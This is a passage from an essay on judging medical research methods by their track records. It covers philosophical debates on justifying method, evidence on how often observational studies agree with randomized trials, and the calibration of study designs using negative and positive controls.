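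On their account, the reason to randomize doesn't depend on how often trials have been right. Researchers would ideally hold everything constant except the treatment, and random assignment lets them argue as if they had, because other factors then affect both groups equally. This is close to the slogan Worrall attacked, but the argument doesn't depend on that slogan.

Their example of an opinion poll shows a bigger difficulty. Pollsters can use a procedure whose intervals contain the true figure 99% of the time, and mathematics guarantees this if the sample is random. If people who favour a policy are less willing to answer the phone, the sample isn't random and the 99% means little. Mayo and Miller accept that the assumptions need checking in each inquiry, and they recommend deliberately varying them to see whether the results hold up. But the checks must also be reliable. A procedure that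 "almost surely" reveals an error is one that reveals it with high probability. Where nobody can calculate that probability, the obvious way to find it is to plant errors and count how many the procedure catches, and that count is a track record. So their objection is strong against drawing lessons from the history of science, but weak against records that researchers build by deliberate testing.

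The purpose of the record also matters. Laudan wanted to advise scientists on which methods to use, so he needed to know what caused the successes. A guideline panel mostly has to decide how far to trust existing studies. If only very skilled teams attempt a difficult analysis, their results may have an excellent record even though the analysis adds nothing. The panel can reasonably trust the next such study if a similar team carried it out, but it would be a mistake to tell everyone else to adopt the analysis.

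### Methods that vouch for methods

Checking a method against past results also requires a method. Someone has to gather the results, decide which were right and infer from past cases to future ones, and a sceptic can ask what justifies each step. Sankey (1996) examines this problem through a dispute between Laudan and Worrall, the critic of randomization, in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*.

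Worrall objected in 1988 that Laudan allowed every principle of scientific method to change over time. If no principle stays fixed, Worrall argued, we can judge whether science has progressed only by the standards we happen to hold now. Laudan answered that a principle gains no support from having always been popular. Even if people had reasoned in the same way since science began, a sceptic could still ask why it was a good way to reason, and the proper reply is to show that some methods work better than others. Worrall thought this reply could never be complete, because the sceptic could ask for a reason to accept any evidence Laudan offered for a method. At some point, therefore, one has to stop arguing and "dig in one's heels".

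Laudan stopped at R1 because he thought that almost all philosophers of science already accepted it, and that if it was unsound, so was every other general rule for learning from experience. Sankey concedes that sceptics can question R1 too. But he thinks Laudan is entitled to ignore them, because they demand a higher kind of justification than scientists ever ask for, and because R1 remains open to revision if induction stops working. Freedman goes further, conceding that anyone who takes standards from scientific practice has to accept that they vary with the practice. She considers this a form of relativism, but one that leaves room for rational criticism of science.

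According to Mayo and Miller, Worrall's starting point consists of little more than R1 and a preference for theories that predict something new. If so, he and Laudan agree fairly closely about where to stop the regress. The regress does not favour ranking by design either. The proof that random assignment is unbiased applies to a real trial only if somebody drew the lots fairly and recorded the outcomes honestly, and a sceptic can ask for evidence of that too.

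A narrower circularity is more worrying in practice. Researchers who score observational studies by whether they agree with randomized trials assume that the trials are right, so their record could never show trials to be the worse method.

### Reliability beyond rigour

Nancy Cartwright and four co-authors doubt that reliability should be attributed to methods. In *The Tangle of Science* (2022), they attribute it to the products of science, which include instruments, concepts and measuring procedures as well as claims. They call a product reliable if people can count on it to do what they need in the setting where they use it.

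Rigour, in the sense Cartwright and her co-authors criticize, means following precise rules that guarantee the conclusion if the inputs are correct. A randomized trial can be rigorous, but only about the average effect on the people who took part. They discuss a phone app meant to improve nutrition and health in Indonesia. It will work only if the right people can enter the data, they trust the advice, and a health professional is nearby when the app tells them to see one. No trial method supplies this knowledge, and each piece of it is uncertain. Cartwright and her co-authors argue that a product's reliability comes from the whole body of supporting work, which they call a tangle. A good tangle contains many kinds of work that support one another as well as the product, and parts of it have also been used in distant areas of science.

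Their example of a failure is the Vajont Dam in Italy, where a landslide into the reservoir in 1963 sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people. They say the engineers relied on geological knowledge that was too general and hadn't been tested enough on the local limestone. That knowledge may have had a good record elsewhere.

Trials may owe part of their record to the experienced staff and stable clinics that usually support them, in which case the record won't carry over to a trial without them. This is a useful warning for anyone ranking methods, but it doesn't offer much of an alternative. It's hard to see how a panel could score a method together with all the conditions that support it, and people often discover which condition was missing only after something has gone wrong.

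### Which studies share a record?

A single study is either right or wrong, so its reliability has to be the success rate of a class of similar studies, and every study belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arose as an objection to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose someone recognizes a friend across a street at dusk. The process could be vision, vision in poor light, or recognizing that particular friend at that distance, and each may have a different success rate. Goldman's critics, notably Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, argued that we can't use his theory to judge whether a belief is justified until somebody specifies which process counts.

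The doctor has the same problem with the study of medical records. Suppose that 400 of 500 observational studies with known answers (80%) were right about whether a treatment worked. Of these, 50 were cohort studies of drugs and deaths, and 30 of them (60%) were right. In three of the 50, physicians may have favoured fitter patients when prescribing, and only one of those three was right. The doctor's study belongs to all of these classes. It is also the only member of a still narrower class, so the success rate of that class must be either 0% or 100%.

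For problems like this, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The doctor would then probably settle on 60%, since three studies are too few to give a rate. Statisticians can also blend the classes, giving the narrow one more weight as its record grows. Under either approach, the doctor still has to decide which features should define a class. One could sort the 50 cohort studies by how physicians chose the patients or by the first letter of the lead researcher's name, and with so few studies either might appear to matter. Sorting by how patients were chosen is preferable because we understand how choosing fitter patients distorts a result, and this is knowledge about design.

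A hierarchy doesn't avoid the problem of choosing classes, since GRADE treats all observational studies as one class when it gives them the same starting level. Schmaus (1996), in *The Empirical Character of Methodological Rules*, concludes that Laudan's approach can yield rules only for particular contexts. If that's correct, a track record might support preferring trials when physicians choose who gets a drug and the effect is likely to be moderate, but it wouldn't support a single ranking for all of medicine.

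### How little a short record proves

Narrower classes have shorter records, and a short record is weak evidence of reliability, even if it has no errors. If a method's true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 tests, the limit is about 14%. A method that gets one answer in seven wrong would still have a perfect record after 20 tests almost 5% of the time.

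| Tests, all without error | Highest error rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

For all but the shortest records, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tests. Twenty clean tests can't rule out an error rate of 14%, but they fit a rate of zero better, so the limit is not a best guess. A single error in those 20 tests would raise the limit to about 22%.

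Ranking two methods by track record can take hundreds of tests. Suppose one method is right in 20 tests out of 20 and another in 17 out of 20. If the two were equally reliable, all three errors would still fall on the same method by chance about 23% of the time. Researchers would need about 200 tests with known answers for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level.

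These calculations are also optimistic, because they assume that the tests are independent and resemble the questions the method will be used to answer next. Twenty studies that use the same hospital database may all be wrong for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. Each test of a research method is also a whole study with a known answer, so nobody will ever collect three million of them. Anyone who needs to rule out very rare failures will have to argue at least partly from how the method works.

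## How often randomized and observational studies agree

Observational studies have their longest track record on treatments that researchers have also tested in randomized trials. Reviewers have compared the two methods across thousands of studies. They count how often observational studies disagree with trials, treating the trials' answers as correct. Trials are sometimes wrong, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the observational study was mistaken.

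Their usual measure is a ratio of ratios, the relative risk in the observational study divided by the relative risk in the trial. For the doctor's drug, the relative risk of death is 0.40 in the medical records and 0.98 in the trial, so the ratio is 0.41. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. When the outcome is bad, such as death, a ratio below 1 means the observational study made the treatment look better than the trial did.

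### Agreement on average

The broadest comparison comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, gathered 47 reviews that compared trials with observational studies of the same health questions. They could pool 34 of these, which covered 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies. They divided the trials' effect estimates by those of the observational studies and found an average ratio of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). So where observational studies found a relative risk of 0.80, trials would on average find about 0.86. For drugs alone, the ratio was 1.12.

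Toews and colleagues have low certainty in this result, partly because most of the reviews had weaknesses of their own and partly because the reviews' results differed by much more than chance would explain. Statistical adjustment may help. In seven reviews whose observational studies used propensity scores (a way of matching people who were equally likely to get the treatment), the ratio was 1.00, compared with 1.07 in eleven reviews whose studies did not. But the interval for the first figure runs from 0.86 to 1.17, so there may be no real difference.

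In *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined 346 drug meta-analyses, published between 2009 and 2018, that had pooled randomized trials with non-randomized studies. They separated the two types of study and compared their results. The average ratio of non-randomized to randomized estimates was 0.95, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.02. For observational studies alone it was 0.98. Experiments in which the researchers controlled the treatment but did not assign it by chance differed most from the trials. Their ratio was 0.81, meaning they made drugs look clearly better than the trials did.

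Cochrane's summary for the public, *How similar are estimates of treatment effectiveness*, reports that estimates from randomized and observational studies "differ only very slightly" on average. This is a fair description of the averages, but it does not justify a doctor reading an observational study as if it were a trial.

### Why the average says little about one study

Suppose half of all observational studies give a relative risk 0.7 times the correct one and the other half give one 1.43 times the correct one. Reviewers average these ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the two errors cancel, so the average ratio would be 1.00 even though no study was close to correct. If a drug's true relative risk were 0.80, half the studies would report 0.56, a large benefit, and the other half would report 1.14, a modest harm. More studies would only make the reviewers surer that the average is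 1.00.

In 35% of Salcher-Konrad and colleagues' meta-analyses, the odds ratio (a measure similar to the relative risk) from one type of study was at least twice that from the other. Non-randomized studies gave the more favourable result in 65 of these cases, and trials in 56. Trials and non-randomized studies also led to different statistical conclusions about whether the drug worked in 37.6% of the meta-analyses.

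That last figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. If two unbiased trials of an effective drug each have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result, only one of them will do so 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). In most of the 37.6%, one type of study showed an effect and the other was inconclusive. The two types directly contradicted each other in only four of the 346 cases.

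A fairer test is whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. They did in 15.6% of the meta-analyses, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. But this test misses many real disagreements, because the studies were mostly small. The typical question had three trials and two non-randomized studies, and half of the trials had about 100 participants or fewer.

Salcher-Konrad and colleagues also estimated how much the ratio varies between questions, beyond the variation due to chance. The standard deviation was 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, so the ratio for about 95% of questions is within a factor of 1.7 of the average. When the outcome was death, the standard deviation was only 0.11, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.24. The two methods may have agreed better on deaths partly because recording a death requires no interpretation.

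These figures could understate the disagreement because they cover only studies that the original reviewers judged similar enough to pool. Other reviewers may have kept randomized and observational studies separate because their results disagreed.

The contrast between average and spread is even starker in nutrition. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, matched single trials of diets and supplements with the most similar cohort studies they could find. In the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, the average ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.91 to 1.10), and they concluded that the two designs generally gave similar results. But their 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the ratio for a new pair would fall, runs from 0.64 to 1.56.

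The trial and the cohort study pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs. About 70% of the trials and 74% of the cohort studies had relative risks below 1, so about 32 pairs would have matched even if the cohort results had been unrelated to the trial results. Many of these diets and supplements probably do very little, and when an effect is tiny, the direction a study finds is mostly luck, so the low match rate doesn't show that the cohort studies were worthless. But if both methods usually find effects near zero, they will agree on average whether or not either can detect the larger effects.

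### Imitating 32 trials

Some disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. A cohort study may include older patients than the trial did, or compare the drug with no treatment when the trial compared it with another drug. Researchers can reduce this problem with target trial emulation, in which they write down the protocol of a trial and then follow it as closely as possible with observational data.

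The best-known attempt is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the project's attempts to imitate 32 drug trials using records from three US insurance databases. For each trial, the team searched the records for equivalents of the trial's patients, treatments, outcome and length of follow-up. Before looking at how patients on each drug had fared, they checked that they had enough patients and had measured the main confounders, and they publicly registered the protocol.

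They compared people who had just started the drug with people who had just started the alternative, matching them on propensity scores built from more than 100 characteristics. Ten of the trials used a placebo, which insurers don't record because doctors don't prescribe it. For these, the comparison group was people starting another drug that the team expected not to affect the outcome.

The correlation between the trial and database results was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. In 66% of the pairs, the database estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. The average difference was almost zero, but about 95% of the differences fell within a range equivalent to ratios of 0.68 to 1.48. The difference was statistically significant in six pairs, when chance alone would be expected to produce one or two.

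After seeing where imitation had been difficult, the team divided the trials into 16 that they had imitated closely and 16 that they had not. An imitation did not count as close if, for example, treatment began in hospital, where the databases don't record drugs, or if the drug took a long time to work. The correlation was 0.93 for the close imitations and 0.53 (interval 0.00 to 0.83) for the others. The six pairs below show the range. Most of the numbers are hazard ratios, which are relative risks that account for when events happen.

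| Trial and type of drug | Trial result (95% interval) | Database before matching on propensity scores | Database after matching (95% interval) | Close imitation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEADER, diabetes | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 0.57 | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | Yes |
| RECORD1, blood clots | 0.25 (0.14–0.47) | 0.25 | 0.17 (0.10–0.29) | Yes |
| EINSTEIN PE, blood clots | 1.12 (0.75–1.68) | 0.73 | 0.67 (0.55–0.80) | Yes |
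| ONTARGET, blood pressure | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) | 0.68 | 0.83 (0.77–0.90) | Yes |
| HORIZON-PFT, osteoporosis | 0.59 (0.42–0.83) | 1.08 | 0.72 (0.55–0.94) | No |
| IMPACT, chronic lung disease | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 1.22 | 1.13 (1.04–1.23) | No |

Matching worked especially well for LEADER. Before matching, the observational data suggested that the diabetes drug prevented 43% of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. After matching, the estimate fell to 18%, close to the trial's 13%. For HORIZON-PFT, the unmatched data made the drug look less effective than it was in the trial, and matching removed most of that bias.

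IMPACT is the worst failure, since the trial and the database gave statistically significant results in opposite directions. The trial enrolled people who were already using inhalers and made them stop when it began, which can itself cause flare-ups. Doctors in ordinary practice don't do this, so the database study may have correctly answered a different question. That explanation fits ONTARGET less well. The team counted the database study as a close imitation of the trial, yet it showed a 17% benefit where the very large trial found none. However, the proportion of women differed between the two by 27 percentage points.

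### How impressive is 0.93?

There are three reasons to be cautious about the high correlations. First, the team devised the split afterwards, so they could have unintentionally chosen criteria that put the failures in the looser group. Second, they picked trials that looked feasible to imitate, and they describe the sample as highly selected. Third, a correlation depends heavily on extreme cases. RECORD1 is the only close imitation with a very large effect. Recalculating from the published estimates without it leaves 15 close imitations and lowers the correlation from 0.93 to about 0.68. Wang and Schneeweiss report that removing one or two possible outliers from the full set gives correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

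However, some disagreement would remain even if the databases were perfect, because trials disagree with one another. EINSTEIN DVT had almost the same design as EINSTEIN PE and tested the same drug, but on clots in the legs instead of the lungs. EINSTEIN PE's result was 1.12 and EINSTEIN DVT's was 0.68, while the database results were 0.67 and 0.75, respectively.

The team finished two of the 32 imitations before the trial results came out, so those two were real predictions. Both agreed with the trials on every measure. But one trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

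Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) got very different results from a much less selective test. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, they used a national cancer registry to try to reproduce 141 trials cited in US cancer guidelines. Even after they adjusted for factors such as age, cancer stage and other illnesses, the correlation between the registry's survival results and the trials' was only 0.26. The registry estimate fell within the trial's confidence interval 70% of the time, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the registry had given the exact answer to the same question. Of the 92 trials that found no significant difference in survival between treatments, the registry showed a significant difference in 57.

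Some of those 57 differences may be real, because the typical registry analysis had 6,543 patients and the typical trial only 396. Small trials also give noisy results, which lowers the correlation whatever the quality of the registry. But the registry recorded only that a patient had chemotherapy, not which drugs, and it didn't measure how well patients could manage daily life, which doctors consider when deciding who can tolerate aggressive treatment. Kumar and colleagues found no feature of a trial that predicted whether the registry would reproduce its result.

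The most recent review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), lies between these two. It collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, mostly of drugs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 pairs that met RCT-DUPLICATE's criteria for close imitation. The average ratio was 0.97, and 83% of the pairs had ratios between 0.70 and 1.43. Here too, errors in opposite directions offset each other in the average, with a ratio of 0.76 for blood clots in the veins and 1.20 for respiratory outcomes.

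This supports the idea that close imitation helps, though 29 of the 106 pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. Which kinds of mismatch matter most is less clear. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, Heyard and colleagues reanalysed the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs and traced much of the disagreement to treatment that began in hospital, treatments that patients had to stop, and delayed effects. In the larger collection, however, Wang and colleagues' best model using such features accounted for only about 10% of the variation.

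A more serious problem with the 106 pairs is that, apart from RCT-DUPLICATE's two predictions, the researchers did every imitation after the trial had published its results, and only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result can keep adjusting their analysis until they match it, or leave a failed imitation unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues, who looked only at observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Across 16 questions, those studies estimated effects on mortality that were 31% more favourable than the trials later found. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues found no such average bias (a ratio of 0.95) across 146 questions on which a non-randomized study came first, but they did find disagreement beyond chance in 21% of them, somewhat more than in their full set.

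### Confounding or a different question?

The case of hormone replacement therapy did the most to damage the reputation of observational studies. In the 1980s and 1990s, several observational studies linked the therapy, which relieves menopausal symptoms, to a lower risk of coronary heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) recounts how a large randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, refuted this in 2002. Women who started hormones in the trial had more cardiovascular problems than women who got a placebo.

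The obvious explanation is confounding. According to *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments*, women's ideas about youth and femininity strongly influenced who chose the therapy, and those ideas may be associated with many unmeasured differences in health. One study came close to the trials' results after adjusting for socioeconomic status. But the trials also enrolled older women, so the two kinds of study covered different patients.

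They also differed in when they began following women. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* points out that the observational studies compared periods when women were taking hormones with periods when they were not, a comparison that no trial could make. A trial follows women from the day they start treatment. Suppose that 1,000 women begin taking hormones, and that the treatment gives ten of them a heart attack in the first year that they would otherwise have had a few years later. A study that recruits women who have already taken hormones for a year will miss those ten attacks. It will then count ten fewer attacks over the next few years than if the women had never taken hormones, because the most vulnerable women are no longer in the group. Hormones will seem to prevent heart attacks when they only made them happen sooner, even if the women who chose them were no healthier than the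 rest.

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues tested how much of the conflict came from this. They reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, as a series of trials. At each round of questionnaires, they compared women who had just started hormones with women who had not, and kept them in those groups whatever they did later. The hazard ratio for heart disease was now 1.42 over the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the other women. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the remaining disagreement with the trial.

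The apparent protection largely disappeared even though no one randomized the nurses or measured anything new about them. Hidden differences between women who chose hormones and women who didn't are therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the original conflict. They could still have contributed, since the interval for the early increase ran from 0.92 to 2.20. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which researchers used a Swedish registry to imitate IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. They got mortality ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial, while conventional analyses that mishandled the timing reversed the association.

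Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of job training avoids most of these complications. The National Supported Work programme in the United States gave temporary jobs to people who had trouble finding work, and assigned the places at random. LaLonde kept the people who got places but replaced their randomized comparison group with people from national surveys. He checked whether the statistical methods economists used at the time could still match the trial's result. Since the programme and its participants were the same in both analyses, any error had to come mainly from the comparison group. He concluded that the methods could not reliably reproduce the trial's result.

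The selection problem was large. In the version of the data that economists now use most, the trial shows that the programme raised men's yearly earnings by about $1,800. Comparing the trainees with one of the survey samples, without adjustment, suggests that it lowered their yearly earnings by about $15,000, because most men in the survey already had steady jobs. No method can adjust reliably for a difference like that if hardly anyone in the survey resembles the trainees.

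Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, re-examined LaLonde's case after nearly four decades of new methods. They conclude that non-experimental methods sometimes reproduce the trial's results and that researchers can now better tell when they are likely to. When researchers restrict the comparison to people who resemble the trainees, modern methods tend to give estimates similar to one another. Imbens and Xu warn that these estimates can still be wrong, because every method will share the error if the groups differ in something that nobody recorded.

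### What to expect from an observational study

On average, observational studies don't seem to exaggerate benefits by much. Most of the large reviews found an average gap of around 10% or less between their results and those of randomized trials. But an individual study can easily be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and its confidence interval doesn't account for this error. That matters most for the moderate effects that Doll and Peto thought typical of medical progress. An observational relative risk of 0.80 could be due entirely to bias, however many patients the study includes, whereas one of 0.20 is hard to explain by bias alone.

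The better observational studies compare people starting one treatment with people starting a realistic alternative, use detailed records, and set the analysis plan in advance. Their results have often been close to those of randomized trials, so a panel has good reason to trust them more than observational studies in general. But the evidence that they are reliable comes mostly from questions that researchers chose because the data were good and the answer was already known. That evidence is a much stronger reason to use such studies where no trial exists than to let them overrule a sound trial.

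RCT-DUPLICATE also gives some idea of how much selection can bias results. Before propensity-score matching, the database results differed from the trial results by at most a factor of 1.8. This fits Doll and Peto's guess that selection could produce a twofold difference but not a tenfold one. However, nearly all of the RCT-DUPLICATE studies compared one drug with another, which leaves less room for selection than comparing a drug with nothing.

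The estimate from the doctor's medical records differs from the trial's by a factor of 2.5. Even if the drug's true relative risk were 0.75, the most favourable value in the trial's interval, the records estimate would still be off by a factor of 1.9, slightly worse than any of those unmatched comparisons. An error that large would be unusual in a careful study of two similar drugs, but it is much more plausible in a study like the doctor's, which compared people who took the drug with people who didn't.

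## Testing a method when the right answer is uncertain

Reviewers who treat trials as correct can never find that observational studies are the better method. If a study of medical records estimated a drug's effect correctly and the trial did not, the reviewers would still count the disagreement as an error in the records study.

Errors in the reference standard (the answer that testers treat as correct) also distort the scores. Suppose researchers have used both trials and observational studies to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a treatment works, and reviewers use the trials as the reference standard. The trials are right on 80 questions, since many were small, the observational studies are right on 95, and the two methods make their mistakes independently. On the 80 questions that the trials got right, the observational studies agree with them on 76. On the other 20, the observational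 studies are right 19 times, but the reviewers count those 19 answers as errors. They count the one question that both methods got wrong as a success. The observational studies therefore score 77%, although they are right 95% of the time. A perfect method would score only 80%, and a method that made exactly the same mistakes as the trials would score 100%.

The reviewers would also find 77% agreement if the trials were right 95% of the time and the observational studies 80%, so they can't tell from agreement alone which method is better. If they knew that the trials were right 80% of the time, they could calculate that the observational studies were right (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 95%, of the time. But to know that, they would need right answers from another source. The calculation also assumes that the two methods make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if, say, both rely on the same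 unreliable diagnosis. Using only large, careful trials as the standard reduces the problem, but it relies on strength of design to identify the right answers, when the track record was supposed to test whether strength of design deserves that trust.

### Questions with known answers

Researchers can test a method on questions whose answers don't depend on a trial. Dabigatran and warfarin both prevent blood clots, and nobody thinks that either drug causes or prevents ingrowing toenails. The true relative risk of an ingrowing toenail on one drug compared with the other is therefore 1. If researchers compare users of the two drugs and find a relative risk of 1.5, with a narrow confidence interval, the excess must come from something other than the drugs. A question whose true answer is believed to be "no effect" is called a negative control. Researchers can use negative controls to test both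 trials and observational studies, without assuming that either method is more reliable.

Results from only a few negative controls are hard to interpret. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers also tested three negative controls, which shouldn't affect the risk of the disease: a broken arm, concussion and having one's tonsils out. Two of the three had a statistically significant link with the disease. A reader could reject the whole study, believe only the effects larger than those two, or attribute the two links to chance. With several dozen negative controls, researchers can measure how large the study's errors usually are.

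### False alarms in three drug-safety designs

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested three common designs. They took the designs from two published papers that they considered excellent and repeated the analyses in similar American databases. The first was a cohort study of isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and liver injury. The second was a case-control study of sertraline, an antidepressant, and bleeding in the upper gut. The third examined the same drug and outcome as the second in a self-controlled case series, which compares each person's time on the drug with their time off it. All three analyses gave results similar to the published ones.

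For each outcome, they then looked for drugs that do not cause it. They started with every drug that had a current US label and removed any whose label mentioned the outcome or anything related to it, any that a standard reference book listed as a cause, and any that a published study had shown to cause it. This left 37 drugs for liver injury and 67 for bleeding. They analyzed each one the same way as the original drug, and had enough data to get an estimate for 34 of the first set and 46 of the second. If chance were the only source of error, about two drugs in each set would have produced a statistically significant result.

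| Design | Result for the original drug (95% interval) | False alarms among negative controls | Average bias, as a ratio | Range covering 95% of biases | Original drug's p-value after calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort (isoniazid) | 4.0 (2.7–6.0) | 17 of 34 | 0.95 | 0.33–2.7 | 0.01 |
| Case-control (sertraline) | 2.2 (1.9–2.5) | 33 of 46 | 2.5 | 1.2–4.9 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled case series (sertraline) | 2.1 (1.8–2.4) | 33 of 46 | 2.2 | 1.3–3.8 | 0.84 |

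The biases in the table come from a fitted error distribution. The estimates for the negative controls differ partly by chance, especially for rarely used drugs (one had 67 users and another had 884,644). Schuemie and colleagues assumed that each estimate, on the logarithmic scale, is the sum of a bias and a chance error. The standard error gives the likely size of the chance error. They also assumed that the biases follow a bell curve, and found the mean and standard deviation that best fit all the estimates. For the cohort design these were −0.05 and 0.54, for the case-control design 0.90 and 0.35, and for the self-controlled design 0.79 and 0.28.

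The cohort design had almost no bias on average, but half of its negative controls produced false alarms because its errors were large in both directions. The case-control design made the typical harmless drug appear to multiply the risk of bleeding by 2.5, partly because some of the control drugs treat ulcers or anaemia, so people who bleed are more likely to be taking them. But when the team removed six such drugs, the average fell only to 2.1.

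Sertraline's result of 2.2 had a p-value below 0.001, which is very strong evidence against it by the usual standard. But the result was similar to those for drugs that don't cause bleeding. The case-control design, in this database, therefore could not have distinguished sertraline from a harmless drug, though this doesn't show that sertraline is safe. Isoniazid's result did stand out from those of its controls.

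### The calibrated test

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from "no effect" as the one observed if the treatment does nothing. The usual calculation assumes the design has no bias. The calibrated calculation instead uses the errors found in the negative controls.

Suppose that a design's negative controls have log estimates that average 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 after allowing for chance. A new study with the same design and database finds a relative risk of 1.8, which is 0.59 on the log scale, with a standard error of 0.15. The usual test divides 0.59 by 0.15 to get a z of 3.9, and p is about 0.0001. The calibrated test subtracts the average bias and adds the spread of the biases to the standard error:

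z = (0.59 − 0.20) / √(0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.39 / 0.335 = 1.16

The p-value is now about 0.25. A drug with no effect would give a result this extreme a quarter of the time.

More patients would hardly help, because even unlimited data, which would shrink the standard error to zero, would raise z only to 1.29. With this design, an estimate of increased risk has to exceed 2.2 to be significant, however many people are in the database. If a better design's negative controls averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same result of 1.8 would have a z of 3.6 and remain highly significant.

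Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how calibration would affect published research. They searched ten years of medical papers by computer and found 4,970 observational studies that gave an effect estimate in the abstract. Of these estimates, 82% were statistically significant. When the team recalculated them assuming a bias that averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% were significant, so they concluded that at least 54% of findings with p below 0.05 would lose significance. With a bias that averaged 0.5 and had a standard deviation of 0.5, only 14% of the estimates would still be significant.

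The 54% depends on an assumption about bias, since nobody ran negative controls for those thousands of studies. The assumed spread is close to what Salcher-Konrad and colleagues later found across drug questions in general, but more than twice what they found for deaths, so "at least" is too strong for some kinds of study. Many of the findings that lost significance could still be real effects that the studies were too biased to establish.

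### Adding effects of a known size

Negative controls measure a design's errors only when the true effect is zero. To correct a confidence interval, researchers also need to know how the errors behave when a treatment has an effect. That requires positive controls, which are questions where the treatment has an effect of known size, but real ones are scarce. Even when everyone agrees that a drug causes some harm, they seldom know exactly how much, and the amount may differ between populations. Doctors who know about the harm also take steps to avoid it, which changes the data.

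In their 2018 paper, Schuemie and colleagues made positive controls artificially. If 100 people got an ingrowing nail while taking dabigatran, the researchers added 100 invented cases among dabigatran users, which raised the true relative risk from 1 to 2. They first fitted a model that predicted from people's records who was likely to get an ingrowing nail, then assigned most of the invented cases to people at high predicted risk. Assigning them at random would have diluted any confounding in the real cases.

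They tested four designs taken from published studies of gut bleeding. They ran each design on 50 negative controls and on positive controls with relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 4, then counted how many of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

| Design | Intervals containing the truth, true relative risk 1 | After calibration | Intervals containing the truth, true relative risk 4 | After calibration |
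| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort, no adjustment | 47% | 98% | 22% | 98% |
| Cohort, matched on propensity scores | 88% | 94% | 84% | 96% |
| Case-control | 30% | 96% | 6% | 91% |
| Self-controlled case series | 60% | 92% | 38% | 94% |

The calibrated intervals also did well when the team calibrated each negative control, and the positive controls made from it, using only the others.

The two cohort designs come from studies that had contradicted each other. One implied that people on dabigatran had less than half as much bleeding as people on warfarin (a ratio of 0.46), while the other, which used matched patients, found 28% more. The first study did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In the team's versions of the studies, calibration made the unadjusted study's interval far wider and left the matched study's almost unchanged. A reader who knew nothing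 about propensity scores could have used the negative controls to tell which study to trust.

Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial cases have no unmeasured confounding, because the model that assigns them can use only what is in the records. The positive controls may therefore make a design look better than it is.

### Do the controls share the real question's bias?

Calibration relies on the assumption that the bias in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the negative controls. In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) used simulations to show that calibrated tests can be too cautious when this assumption is slightly wrong and can give too many false alarms when it is badly wrong. Nobody knows how wrong it is in real data. It may fail for a newly marketed drug,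 for example, because doctors prescribe new drugs differently from the older ones that usually serve as controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen also found that calibration can make researchers miss many more real effects. They considered its routine use premature and preferred to report chance error and bias separately.

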